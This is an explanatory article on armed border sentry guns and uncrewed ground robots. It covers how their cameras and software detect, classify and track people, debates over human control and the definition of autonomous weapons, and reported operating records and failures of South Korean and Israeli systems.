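# Armed Border Sentries and Ground Robots: How They Identify Targets, How They Fail and Who Controls the Shot

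## What armed sentries and ground robots are, and who decides to fire

An armed sentry is a gun on a motorised mount, connected to cameras and other sensors, that watches an area and can aim itself at a person who enters it. Such guns guard some borders and air bases. Armies have also fitted machine guns to small, uncrewed tracked or wheeled vehicles and sent them into combat. In both cases, software takes over part of what a soldier with a rifle does alone: noticing somebody, identifying what the shape is, and keeping the weapon aimed at it. Whether the software also fires the weapon varies by model, and on some guns it depends on a setting.

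### The machines and their neighbours

The simplest of these machines is the remote weapon station, a powered gun mount that an operator aims and fires from a distance using cameras. The operator may sit in the armoured vehicle beneath it or in a distant bunker, and the mount does not need to recognise anything. It becomes a sentry weapon when software finds people in the camera image and turns the gun to follow them. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) defines sentry weapons as gun turrets that can automatically detect, track and potentially engage targets. Because of the word "potentially", the definition includes guns that cannot fire without a person. The survey, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found only three models, two South Korean and one Israeli.

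An armed ground robot is an uncrewed vehicle that carries a gun or a launcher. Its makers can automate the driving and the shooting separately. For example, the vehicle may steer itself along a track while a soldier does all the aiming, or a soldier may steer by joystick while software keeps the gun pointed at a target. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "autonomous" alone how much of the gun's operation is automated.

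Several better-known weapons share parts of this technology. The automatic guns that defend warships work much like a sentry turret, but they fire heavier rounds and target missiles and aircraft. Drones fly, and many armed drones destroy themselves in the attack. A person has normally assigned a guided missile's target before launch, so its electronics only have to steer it there, though a few types search a given area for a given kind of vehicle or ship. A sentry gun may wait months for a target nobody has named in advance. It can fire repeatedly or not at all, and an operator can look through its sights before it fires. A landmine also waits for its target, and Boulanin and Verbruggen use it as their example of the simplest control rule, which is to detonate if the weight on the mine lies between two values. A turret set to shoot any person inside a zone follows a rule of the same form,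 but it has a far better sensor.

### From a warm patch to a shot

Suppose a figure walks towards a border fence at night. A thermal camera picks up a warm, moving patch and software flags it, which is detection. The software compares the patch with stored or learned patterns and labels it a person rather than a deer, which is classification. Identification means determining whether this person is a lawful target. Tracking keeps the gun pointed at the figure as it moves. Either a person or the machine itself then decides whether to shoot.

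Identification is the hard step, and who may be shot depends on the law that applies at the border. In an armed conflict, a soldier may shoot an enemy fighter on sight unless that fighter is *hors de combat* (out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness), but may not target civilians who take no part in the fighting. Border police in peacetime deal almost entirely with civilians and may use lethal force only as a last resort against a threat to life, so they may not shoot someone just for crossing the border.

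Writers on these weapons use the word "identification" loosely. Boulanin and Verbruggen count matching heat and motion patterns as "target identification", yet they report that the sentry software of the time could recognise only that a target was human, not whether it was a civilian or a soldier. One retired South Korean model, the SGR-A1, could reportedly also recognise raised arms. In the stricter sense of the word, these guns classified people, and whoever was watching had to identify them.

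Engineers can automate each step without the others. An unarmed warehouse patrol robot only detects and reports intruders. On a gun with automatic tracking, a soldier may select a figure on the screen, while the software only keeps the gun aimed at it. A mine goes straight from detection to firing. In Boulanin and Verbruggen's data, 154 military systems automated at least some part of targeting, but only 49 of them could engage targets without an operator's direct involvement. Another 50 used target recognition to help an operator who kept the decision to fire. For 31 more, it was unclear from open sources whether the machine could fire by itself, and nearly all the rest were unarmed.

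The American military lists six steps in an attack: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, the last of which checks the result. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) use this list to argue that it matters which steps are automated, as well as how much is automated. They are much less troubled by software that tracks a man a soldier has already identified than by software that finds the man and leaves a soldier to track him. A soldier who picks the target draws on personal knowledge of the situation, while one who receives it from a machine starts with a suspect already chosen.

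Lundgren and Wood also object to saying that a machine decides anything; they say it executes a process. The distinction matters for a sentry gun because its automated "decision" to fire comes from a rule, such as shooting any person inside the zone who doesn't answer the warning. Somebody wrote that rule or switched it on earlier, perhaps months earlier, without having seen the figure at the fence.

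### Three modes of control at one fence

With a human in the loop, the gun finds the figure, turns towards it, alerts an operator and fires only if the operator approves. With a human on the loop, the gun goes through the same steps but then fires by itself, perhaps after a recorded warning, unless the operator stops it. An operator who looks away therefore lets the shot go ahead. With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises in real time, and whether the gun fires depends on its settings and on how the figure behaves in front of the camera.

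One turret can work in all three modes. DODAAM, which makes South Korea's Super aEgis II, reportedly built them in as settings, so a viewer cannot tell from a photograph of the gun who controls it.

Armies usually justify automatic fire by lack of time, and for some weapons this is reasonable. Some devices shoot down anti-tank missiles just before they hit a vehicle. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a calculation that one with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away. An operator could not approve a shot in that time. The argument is weak for a lone person walking in the open. DODAAM claims that its turret detects people at 2.2 kilometres in darkness, and a person walking at an ordinary 1.4 metres a second would take about 26 minutes to cover that distance. The argument is somewhat stronger where the ground hides people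 until they are close, or where dozens come at once and one operator has to judge them all.

Sources also disagree about which weapons have a human on the loop. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, considers a commander who can switch a sentry gun on and off. It concludes that this commander is not on the loop, because the running gun selects and engages targets by itself and a person is poor by comparison at monitoring and reacting. A typology from the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, reproduced by Boulanin and Verbruggen, would put the same gun on the loop as long as an operator oversees it and can override it. The *Warfare* entry's own example of an on-the-loop weapon is a self-aiming rifle that times the shot at a target a person has chosen, but the American rules would class that rifle as semi-autonomous. A government's promise of "a human on the loop" therefore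 guarantees little, because it leaves open whether the operator sees the figure in time to act and what the gun does if the operator does nothing.

### False alarms, misses and wrong shots

A detector raises a false alarm when it reports a target that is not there, for instance when it mistakes a deer or a flapping tarpaulin for a person. It misses when it fails to report a person who is there, such as one crawling past. Recognition software typically scores each patch of the picture for how much it resembles a person and reports the patches that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so for a given sensor and program, someone has to choose which error to have more of.

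Both errors can affect whether the gun fires, but they do not always do so. A false alarm leads to a wrong shot only if an operator approves the shot, fails to stop it, or is absent. A correct detection can also lead to a wrong shot. If the turret labels a farmer looking for a goat as a "person", the label is correct, and a test of how well the detector finds people would count it as a success. Accuracy figures for such systems therefore mean little unless one knows whether the test was for "a person" or "a lawful target".

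An armed sentry can also fail by not firing at an attacker, which endangers soldiers who rely on it to guard them while they sleep. The detector may miss the attacker, the operator may mistake him for a shepherd, or the gun may jam. A gun that needs approval for each shot also cannot fire when the data link drops, and its designers have to decide whether they want that. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Trophy, an Israeli system that protects vehicles against missiles, apparently shuts down on an uncrewed vehicle when it loses contact with its operator. This protects bystanders but leaves the vehicle exposed. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure.

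### Why "autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no universally accepted definition of a fully autonomous weapon and no agreed test for one. Most people cite the American definition in Directive 3000.09, under which a weapon is autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version said "human operator". The new version drops "human", but Human Rights Watch points out that it still defines an operator as a person.

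This wording classifies a gun by what it can do, so it covers supervised guns as well as unsupervised ones. Taken literally, it would also cover a turret whose owner never uses the automatic mode. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives a narrower reading, in which the weapon must be authorised, as well as able, to select and engage targets by itself. Under the American definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, though Just Security finds it unclear what the Pentagon means by such a group. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

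An operator who marks three figures on a screen for the gun to shoot has selected the targets. It is less clear who selects them when the operator draws a zone on a map and tells the gun to shoot anyone in it. Government experts have argued over this point under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Their draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if an operator has set the target's parameters. According to a United Nations transcript of September 2026, the experts understood a "specific group of targets" to include a formation that personnel picked out themselves, but not a category within which the system finds its own targets. On that reading, a gun told to shoot anyone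 in a zone is autonomous.

The word "identify" was also disputed. The chair's earlier text had only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a civil-society record of the talks, ranks the choice of functions among the most debated issues of that week in 2025. The chair later restored "identify" and, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, added the line about parameters to address the worry that the word would narrow the definition. For example, if identifying means establishing that somebody is a lawful target, a sentry gun that shoots at anything shaped like a person does not identify its targets, and its owner could claim that the text does not cover it. ICRC (2026), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, called the experts' characterisation workable and urged states not to narrow it. The experts adopted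 their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a second United Nations transcript. In November the convention's member states gave themselves two more years to draft an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

Lundgren and Wood think that the search for a single definition is the mistake. The American wording sweeps in landmines and missile interceptors, and read strictly it drops a weapon that has broken down, because a broken weapon no longer "can" do anything. Demanding definitions err in the other direction. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a bar no sentry gun comes near, and could then state that it had no fully autonomous weapons.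 (It has since softened the wording.)

Their alternative is a template. It starts from machine-based weapons that, when working properly, identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. The user then specifies the level of autonomy, the functions that run automatically and the class of target. A turret that waits for approval would be described as an anti-personnel weapon with autonomy in detection, classification and tracking, and switching on its automatic mode would add engagement to the list. This describes a sentry gun better than a yes or no answer to whether it is autonomous. But the template has no scale for the level of autonomy, and a gun that always waits for a person still qualifies as a kind of autonomous weapon system even if tracking is its only automatic function. That is workable for a researcher comparing turrets, but a treaty that bans or permits weapons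 needs a dividing line, which the template's users would have to draw themselves.

### What outsiders can know

Public information about these machines comes from sources that vary widely in quality. Armies and manufacturers choose which operating records and brochures to release. Accident inquiries can be more detailed, because investigators may obtain logs and question the crew, but they cover only accidents that came to light, and governments can withhold parts of them. Academic tests of recognition software depend on images that researchers may share. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that military datasets are often classified and do not circulate even among the people who develop the technology. Experiments on human supervisors use volunteers or soldiers and simulated targets, so mistakes do not kill anyone. Researchers can use probability theory to calculate what follows from a given false-alarm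 rate, but not to find the rate of a real gun, which its owner has good military reasons to keep secret. Laws and directives are easier to obtain, but they set out only what should happen.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) concedes that writing about some military systems takes educated guesswork, because much of their design is classified or only partly public. Claims with little evidence behind them can then spread widely. For example, Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey repeats the claim that every user of the Super aEgis II keeps it in the mode that requires human approval. The survey cites a 2015 BBC article, but the claim comes from the manufacturer.

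## How a machine detects, classifies and aims at a person

A sentry gun usually has two cameras, one for daylight and one thermal. The day camera records colour video and has a powerful zoom. The thermal camera records infrared radiation, which all objects give off and warmer ones give off more strongly, so it also works in complete darkness. A laser rangefinder on the turret measures distance by timing a pulse of light to the target and back, which takes about 13 millionths of a second for a person 2 kilometres away. Army Guide's *Super aEgis I Robot*, a catalogue entry for a sister model of the Super aEgis II, lists all three sensors, along with software for detecting, tracking and firing.

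### From camera to gun

A person stands out in a thermal image only by looking warmer or cooler than the background. Engineers usually assume a difference of 2 degrees Celsius when they calculate how far a camera can see, but *Thermal Imager Range* (Perić, Livada and colleagues, 2019) points out that nobody in the field can know the real figure. Materials also vary in how readily they radiate heat, and a 1% difference in that property has the same effect on the image as a temperature difference of 0.6 to 0.9 degrees. A 2 or 3% difference is therefore enough to make a stone stand out from the soil as clearly as a person is assumed to. The contrast can also vanish when the ground, which warms and cools over the day, passes through the target's temperature. The simple range estimates in *The Truth About Range Data*, a white paper from the camera maker Leonardo DRS, no longer apply at that point.

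Once the detection software marks a patch of the image as a possible person, a tracker follows it from frame to frame. The tracker predicts where the patch will appear next and looks for the best match near that point, so it can keep following someone who disappears behind a bush for a second. But when two people cross paths, it may start following the wrong one. If an operator had approved a shot at the first person, the gun would then be pointed at the second.

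The gun has to point in a different direction from the camera, because a bullet falls as it flies, drifts with the wind and takes time to arrive. Even if a heavy machine-gun round kept its muzzle speed of roughly 900 metres a second, it would take more than a second to travel a kilometre, and a person walking across the line of fire moves about a metre and a half in that time. The fire-control computer uses the distance from the rangefinder and the person's speed from the tracker to calculate an aim point above and ahead of the person. This prediction fails if the person stops or turns, or if the rangefinder's laser pulse reflected off a fence post in front of them.

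Some recent products concentrate on aiming. The Israeli company Smartshooter sells a rifle sight that Australia's armed forces chose for evaluation in 2025. The sight locks onto a moving target, calculates the aim point and reportedly blocks the trigger while the chance of a hit is low. The same technology can go on a remotely controlled mount. The Israeli army has claimed that the technology quadruples a soldier's chance of hitting the target. Even if that is right, it helps the soldier hit the chosen person whether or not the choice was correct.

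On a sentry gun that needs approval to fire, a human operator becomes involved once the software has detected someone. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the SGR-A1 and Israel's Sentry Tech could reportedly only alert an operator, who then took control of the gun, spoke to the person through a loudspeaker and decided whether to shoot. DODAAM originally designed the Super aEgis II to carry out every step without an operator, but added safeguards after prospective buyers worried about mistakes. In the mode that requires approval, an operator has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. Operators see the person mainly through the turret's own cameras, so their judgement depends on how much detail the images show.

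### How distance limits what anyone can know

Engineers measure that detail by counting pixels across the target. The method goes back to John Johnson, who in 1957 and 1958 worked out how many pairs of dark and light bars a viewer must make out across a target to perform a given task. Each pair takes two pixels. Perić and colleagues give the standard criteria as 2 pixels to detect a target, 7 to recognise it and 13 to identify it, while Leonardo DRS uses 1.5, 6 and 12 for thermal cameras. Both sets of figures are for people looking at a screen, and only half of viewers succeed at those pixel counts.

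Leonardo DRS counts pixels across a target's "critical dimension", the square root of its height times its width. For a standing person 1.8 metres tall and half a metre wide, this is 0.95 metres. A buyer who applies the same pixel criteria to the person's full height will overestimate the camera's range by a factor of nearly two.

Perić and colleagues compared three camera systems that their own institute had developed for border protection. The shortest-range system has a thermal sensor with 17-micrometre pixels and a lens with a 225-millimetre focal length. A person's height in pixels equals their actual height times the focal length, divided by the pixel size times the distance. At 500 metres, a person 1.8 metres tall is therefore 1.8 × 0.225 ÷ (0.000017 × 500), or about 48 pixels tall. At 2 kilometres, the same person is about 12 pixels tall and 3 wide.

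| Distance | Width covered by one pixel | Height of a 1.8 m person | Pixels across the critical dimension | Width of the whole view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 3.8 cm | 48 pixels | 25 | 24 m |
| 1 km | 7.6 cm | 24 pixels | 13 | 48 m |
| 2 km | 15 cm | 12 pixels | 6 | 97 m |

At 2 kilometres, about half of viewers could recognise the figure as a person, and at 1 kilometre about half could "identify" it in the industry's sense of the word. Leonardo DRS requires about 21 pixels for nine in ten viewers to identify the figure, which means the person would have to come within 600 metres.

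A long lens provides this detail by narrowing the view. At 2 kilometres the camera in the example covers a strip less than 100 metres wide, so the turret has to sweep back and forth or turn to a position supplied by another sensor. A 19-millimetre lens on a sensor with the same pixel size gives a much wider view, but a person is 4 pixels tall at 500 metres and a single pixel at 2 kilometres. Leonardo DRS lists a detection range of 850 metres for a person using a camera of this kind. The person would be 2.4 pixels tall at that distance and 20 pixels tall at about 100 metres.

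Leonardo DRS reviewed the data sheets of five companies that sell automatic detection software for security cameras. Most required 6 or 7 pixels per metre of target, or 11 to 13 pixels for a person's full height. The 225-millimetre camera provides that out to about 2 kilometres. These are sellers' figures, and the programs behind them are trade secrets.

The pixel formula also leaves out the air, the weather, lens blur and clutter in the scene. Perić and colleagues estimate that the same 225-millimetre camera could recognise a person at 2.0 kilometres based on laboratory measurements, but at 1.0 kilometre based on a computer model developed by the American army. Their most powerful system would detect a person at 50 kilometres based on geometry alone, but at 11.3 kilometres when the model includes bad weather. They list possible errors in a range estimate of 30% from the camera, 100% from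 the atmosphere and 50 to 250% from the scene. Rain matters most at long range. Leonardo DRS calculates that heavy rain shortens one camera's detection range by 40% but barely changes its recognition and identification ranges, which are much shorter.

The ranges in brochures are therefore of little use to buyers. Barela, Firmanty and Kastek (2021), in *Measurement and Analysis of the Parameters of Modern Long-Range Thermal Imaging Cameras*, count at least nine methods of calculating them, with results that differ by up to 30%, and three different sizes for the standard human target. They see no sense in comparing catalogue figures unless the makers used the same method and conditions. Army Guide lists 3 kilometres by day and 2.2 by night as the range at which the Super aEgis I can detect, though not necessarily identify, a person. DODAAM claims the same figures for the Super aEgis II. Army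 Guide gives neither the method used nor the weather.

"Identification" in these figures doesn't mean establishing whether somebody is a lawful target. In the US Army's work on vehicles, recognising a target meant telling a tank from a truck or an armoured personnel carrier, and identifying it meant saying which of eight types it was. Leonardo DRS concedes that criteria made for vehicles don't obviously apply to people, but uses them because they work reasonably well most of the time. *Target Recognition and Classification*, from another camera maker, FLIR, replaces "identification" with "Classification of Human Activity" because a thermal camera can't really establish who a person is.

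The gap between detection and identification also affects when an operator should be asked to decide. For the 225-millimetre camera in clear air, the army's model predicts detection of a person at 4.3 kilometres and identification at 1.0. An operator who responds to the earliest possible alarm sees only a warm spot, but in open country usually has time to wait for a better picture, since a person on foot needs about 40 minutes to walk from the first range to the second.

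### Hot spots, movement and neural networks

The simplest detector picks out the hottest pixel in the image, which may be noise or a glint of sunlight. *Detection* (2020) analysed thermal recordings of a small boat sailing away until it disappeared, and looked for the hottest block of neighbouring pixels instead. Larger blocks average out the noise, which lets the software follow the boat further, up to a certain block size. Beyond that size, the block takes in too much of the cooler background and the range falls.

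Other methods detect movement by building a model of the empty scene and flagging whatever differs from it. This suits a fixed gun that watches a fixed fence, but the software can also flag a branch moving in the wind. Template matching, which Boulanin and Verbruggen trace back to the 1970s, compares an object's signature, such as its shape or heat pattern, with a stored library. The software cannot learn new signatures once the weapon is in use. In their 2017 survey, sentry guns were the only weapons that used recognition software on people, and they relied chiefly on heat and motion, which a shepherd produces just as a soldier does.

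Engineers train a neural network by showing it many labelled images and adjusting it until its answers match the labels. The network can then combine outline, posture and texture, so it may distinguish a person from a deer that is just as warm and moves just as fast. Whether it does depends on the training images. A network trained on people walking upright in summer may do badly on people crouching in snow, a problem engineers call distribution shift.

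When Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote, developers of target recognition used machine learning only in experiments, partly because nobody could predict how a trained network would respond to unfamiliar input. Research has since shifted heavily towards machine learning. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for finding distant objects in thermal images, and about 64% of them use deep neural networks. That figure covers published research, and armies may have installed other methods. The older methods need no labelled images and run on modest processors, while most of the networks, according to the survey, still need work before they can run in real time on deployed equipment.

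Neural networks also lose much of their advantage at long range. In the worked example, the person fills a box of roughly 600 pixels at 500 metres but only about 40 at 2 kilometres. Researchers in this field usually define a "small target" as one that takes up less than 9 by 9 pixels, and such targets have hardly any shape or texture for a network to learn from. The background keeps all its detail, and vegetation and buildings can resemble a target in shape and brightness. Filters that bring out faint spots often bring out edges in the scenery too, which causes false alarms. Bouwmans and colleagues conclude that no current algorithm seems able to handle all the main difficulties at once, which they attribute partly to the lack of a single large, realistic dataset.

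### From a score to an alarm

For each class its developers trained it on, a network gives a confidence score, typically from 0 to 1. Suppose that in one frame a walker scores 0.91 as a "person", a deer 0.62 and a sun-warmed post 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the software raises an alarm for the walker and a false one for the deer. With a threshold of 0.7, it reports only the walker, but it would also miss a man half hidden by a wall who scored 0.55.

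A score of 0.91 does not necessarily mean that the patch has a 91% chance of being a person. Engineers can check how many patches that scored around 0.91 really were people, then adjust the network so that its scores roughly match such frequencies. The match then holds for conditions like those in which they checked. The network also has a fixed list of classes, so it must either assign an object that isn't on the list, such as a scarecrow, to one of those classes or treat it as background. It may give the wrong answer a high score.

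Designers can reduce false alarms without raising the threshold by requiring a patch to stay above it for several frames, or by requiring both cameras to agree. The first method delays the alarm, and the second loses much of the benefit of a thermal camera at night, when the day camera picks up little. Designers could also set a low threshold for alerting the operator, who can dismiss the alert, and a higher one for turning the gun. Whoever sets these values decides in advance which people the operator is alerted to and how often the operator has to check a false alarm, such as a deer.

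### Surrender, explosives, passwords and uniforms

Makers have claimed that their guns can do more than detect a person. Boulanin and Verbruggen repeat several of these claims, but their sources are a reference website and a BBC article, not test results.

A camera can capture the raised arms that the SGR-A1 reportedly recognised as surrender. Using a 225-millimetre lens under a clear sky in mild weather, Perić and colleagues photographed a man with one hand up at 800 metres and a man with both hands open at about a kilometre. People could make out the hands in an enlarged image, but the paper acknowledges that the man was hard to find in the scene. At 800 metres one pixel covers 6 centimetres, so a hand is perhaps two pixels wide. Software could plausibly pick out raised arms at shorter distances, but people also surrender by lying down or waving a cloth, and a badly wounded person, whom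 the law also protects, may be unable to do any of these. Raised arms also do not always mean surrender, since a person climbing a fence has both arms in the air.

The claim that the Super aEgis II can sense explosives under a person's outer clothing is harder to believe. A thermal camera records the surface of a coat. A bulky object underneath may block body heat and leave a cooler patch, but the patch doesn't show what the object is made of, so it could just as well be a water bottle. Boulanin and Verbruggen don't give the distance at which the detection is supposed to work, and at 2 kilometres the person in the worked example is only 3 pixels wide. A different kind of sensor might do better, but Army Guide lists none for the sister model.

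Passwords are technically simpler to check. According to *SGR-1 sentry robot*, an entry in Military Periscope's commercial weapons database, the SGR-A1 treats anyone who enters the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas as an enemy, then tries to identify the person by voice recognition and an access code. Software can check a known phrase fairly easily if the audio is clear, but outdoors it may not be, and sound takes a second and a half to travel 500 metres and nearly six seconds to travel 2 kilometres. The person also has to hear the challenge, understand it and know the answer. A correct answer suggests a friend, though an enemy may have learned the code. A wrong answer or silence could come from an attacker, a lost farmer, a defector or someone who is deaf. The voice check can therefore clear people, but failing it is little evidence that someone is hostile. The gun would still treat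 everyone who fails as an enemy, because that is its starting assumption.

In 2015, DODAAM was reportedly working on an update that would let the Super aEgis II tell friend from foe by their clothing. Boulanin and Verbruggen do not report a finished product. In daylight and at close range, a colour camera and a trained network might well distinguish two camouflage patterns. A thermal image contains no colour, so most of this information is lost at night, when a sentry gun is supposed to be most useful. Clothing can also mislead, because some fighters wear no uniform and some civilians wear army surplus.

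*Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), written for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, objects to all such target profiles because they are simplified representations of people. PAX is not neutral, since it wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but the paper identifies a problem that better cameras would not solve. A person's legal status depends on context and conduct and can change from one moment to the next. With a sharp enough image, software might establish that a man is carrying a rifle and not a shovel, but where shepherds carry rifles, the operator would still have to find out what he was doing there.

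## Armed sentries on borders and their operating record

When Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed sentry guns in 2017, only South Korea and Israel made and sold them for use against people, and both had developed them to guard a border. The survey describes what the guns could do and who controlled them, but it has no figures for how many alarms they raised, how many were false or how often an operator decided not to fire. The border failures that reporters and investigators have described in most detail involve a broken part, soldiers' mistakes and lost communications, so they reveal little about how well the recognition software works.

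| Weapon | Reported use | Control mode claimed | What is in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1 | South Korea; trials in Iraq and Afghanistan | Human in the loop | A 2008 study described an automatic mode |
| Super aEgis II | Air bases in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates | Human in the loop, by the owner's choice | The gun also has two automatic modes |
| K-6 on a remote mount | South Korean guard posts | Human in the loop | Nothing in the reports suggests otherwise |
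| Sentry Tech | Gaza fence | Human in the loop | Some writers call the guns autonomous |
| Jaguar | Gaza fence | Human in the loop | One journalist reports pre-programmed automatic fire |

### The SGR-A1

The South Korean government began funding the SGR-A1 sentry gun in 2003. Samsung Techwin and Korea University led the work and had prototypes by 2006. A defence ministry official said the aim was for robots to take over guard and observation duties from soldiers at the front. The sentry stood 1.2 metres tall, weighed 117 kilograms and reportedly cost about $200,000. It normally carried a K-3, a light machine gun that soldiers also fire by hand. A built-in recorder kept up to 60 days of video, which investigators could have used to reconstruct a shooting if someone saved the footage in time.

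People still disagree about whether the SGR-A1 could fire by itself. A 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University concluded that it could, in a fully automatic mode, and that a soldier could also fire it manually. Several large news organisations later reported the same. Samsung Techwin denied it. In 2010 its spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said that the robots could watch automatically but could not automatically fire at what they detected. Boulanin and Verbruggen agreed with Samsung in 2017 and added that each gun reportedly needed at least two people, an operator and a commander.

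Both sides may have been accurately describing different versions of the gun. If software already aims a turret and an operator can fire it from a distance, its makers can let it fire by itself by changing little besides the program. A prototype could therefore have had an automatic mode that Samsung later removed or locked. Samsung knew its product best, but it also had a reason to play down a feature that was attracting criticism. A manual or test report for the version that soldiers used would be better evidence than either the study or the denial. Soldiers probably used the gun with a human in the loop, since Boulanin and Verbruggen found that sentry guns in service handed control to people once the guns had detected someone.

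Accounts also conflict on where the SGR-A1 was used. In 2010 the press reported that South Korea had deployed the guns on the demilitarised zone (DMZ), a strip about 4 kilometres wide between the two Koreas. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that no sentry gun has ever been deployed in the zone, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons there. They say the army tried out the SGR-A1 in Afghanistan and Iraq and had retired it by 2017.

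The reason given is weak, because South Korea keeps K-6 heavy machine guns at guard posts inside the zone, as The Korea Herald's *Army faces criticism over unloaded machine guns at frontline posts* reports. The armistice alone therefore can't have kept a lighter gun out, though this does not prove that the SGR-A1 was ever in the zone. The survey cites two press articles for the trials abroad, and the headline of one puts the robots on the DMZ. Part of the disagreement may be about wording. South Korea also has a line of general outposts along the southern edge of the zone, and a reporter could easily describe a gun there as "on the DMZ" when it was legally outside.

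### The Super aEgis II and its buyers

DODAAM finished the Super aEgis II in 2010. It carries a 12.7-millimetre heavy machine gun, a much more powerful weapon than the SGR-A1's. It turns at 60 degrees a second, so it needs at most three seconds to face a person behind it. It also has a speech system for questioning and warning the people it detects.

DODAAM added the password and the human firing command only because prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for less automation than it had offered. Their worry was reasonable, because users reportedly keep the turret at air bases, where most of the people it detects probably work for its owner.

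DODAAM kept the turret's automatic modes as settings, so the owner of an existing gun can switch off the human approval that earlier buyers asked for. In 2015 the company said that all its customers used the approval mode, but it may not know whether a foreign air force has changed the setting since delivery.

Even the list of customers is uncertain. Boulanin and Verbruggen name Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but their map labels both as countries that "allegedly" use sentry guns. They cite the same BBC article for the exports as for the control mode, and they cite no confirmation from either government.

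They also mention an allegation that South Korean troops used the Athena, a version of the turret mounted on an uncrewed vehicle, in combat in Iraq. One of the two articles they cite dates from 2005, five years before DODAAM finished the turret, so the allegation may concern a different machine. It is too weak to include in the Super aEgis II's record.

### Thirty-two minutes at guard post 250

South Korea's best-documented failure involved a simpler weapon than either of these, a K-6 heavy machine gun that the army had connected to a remote firing system at a guard post in the DMZ. The K-6 has the same calibre as the gun on the Super aEgis II and an effective range of about 1.8 kilometres. Soldiers could fire it from a control room without exposing themselves. It was a remote weapon station with a human in the loop, and reports of the incident mention no automatic detection or tracking.

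On the morning of 3 May 2020, North Korean soldiers fired at this post. United Nations Command (2020), which supervises the armistice, counted four rounds. Ten days later Yang, a South Korean defence reporter, published a timeline from military officials.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:41 | Soldiers hear and feel rounds hit the outer wall |
| 7:45 | Everyone at the post is ready for combat |
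| 7:51 | The deputy commander of the post finds three bullet marks |
| 7:56 | The battalion commander, on his way to work, orders the post to fire back |
| 8:01–8:04 | The post commander tries to fire the K-6 remotely; it does not fire, and three attempts to fix it fail |
| 8:05 | Soldiers find a fourth bullet mark |
| 8:13 | The regimental commander, watching by video link, orders fire with a K-3; soldiers fire 15 rounds |
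| 8:18 | The division commander orders the K-6 to be fired by hand; soldiers fire 15 more rounds |

The K-6's firing pin, the metal rod that strikes the cartridge, had broken, a mechanical failure that better cameras or software would not have prevented. Soldiers had to move a K-3, the same model that the SGR-A1 carried, across the post and fire the first shots by hand. A K-6 with a broken firing pin normally can't be fired by hand either, so the crew presumably replaced the pin or used another gun for the second volley, but Yang does not say which. Yang's shorter report, *Remote K-6 Did Not Operate During GP Response Fire*, puts the regimental commander's order at 8:03, but United Nations Command also found that the South fired back after 32 minutes, which fits the later time.

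The broken pin explains only part of that delay. The post commander first tried to fire after 20 minutes, because the soldiers needed 15 minutes to work out what had happened and get an order, and another five to act on it. The fault then added at most 12 minutes. The attempted repairs took three of those, and for the other nine the post had a gun that did not work and no order yet to use a different one.

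Some critics asked why the post commander had waited for the battalion commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, South Korea's top military command, replied that a battalion commander normally orders fire with heavy weapons such as the K-6, though the post commander may act first. The military also drew criticism for taking ten days to disclose the details. Until then, the public knew about the exchange of fire but not that the remote gun had failed.

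An automatic gun would have had the same firing pin, so it would probably have failed too, even though it would not have needed an order. If it had worked, it might have fired back within seconds at shots that the South Korean military itself considered accidental. Officials pointed out that the North Korean soldiers were changing shifts and walking around without helmets, and that farm work was going on. United Nations Command could not establish whether the shots were deliberate, and North Korea did not formally respond to its request for information. The Command found that both sides had broken the armistice, the South by returning fire. The 32-minute delay at least gave South Korean officers time to consider whether they were under attack, although they eventually ordered 30 rounds fired in reply to four.

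### Shots fired by mistake

The K-6 has also fired by accident. On 28 January 2023 a soldier in the eastern province of Gangwon fired four rounds during a training session with no planned firing, according to the Philippine News Agency. All of them landed on the southern side of the border. Choi, a reporter for the American military newspaper *Stars and Stripes*, identifies the gun as a KR-6, the remotely operated version of the K-6. The K-6 fires about 600 rounds a minute, so four rounds take less than half a second, and an operator who sets it off by mistake can hardly stop it after the first shot.

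Two more cases followed in 2025. At about six in the morning on 23 April, a soldier at a guard post in Cheorwon, inside the DMZ, fired one round towards the North. Officials told The Korea Times that the round had gone through a reinforced door, which probably slowed it enough to keep it from crossing the border. In May, a K-6 of the 25th Infantry Division, on the western front, also fired one round northwards. *Accidental Machine Gun Discharge Toward North at Western Front GOP*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that the first gun went off during an inspection, and The Korea Herald reports the same of the second.

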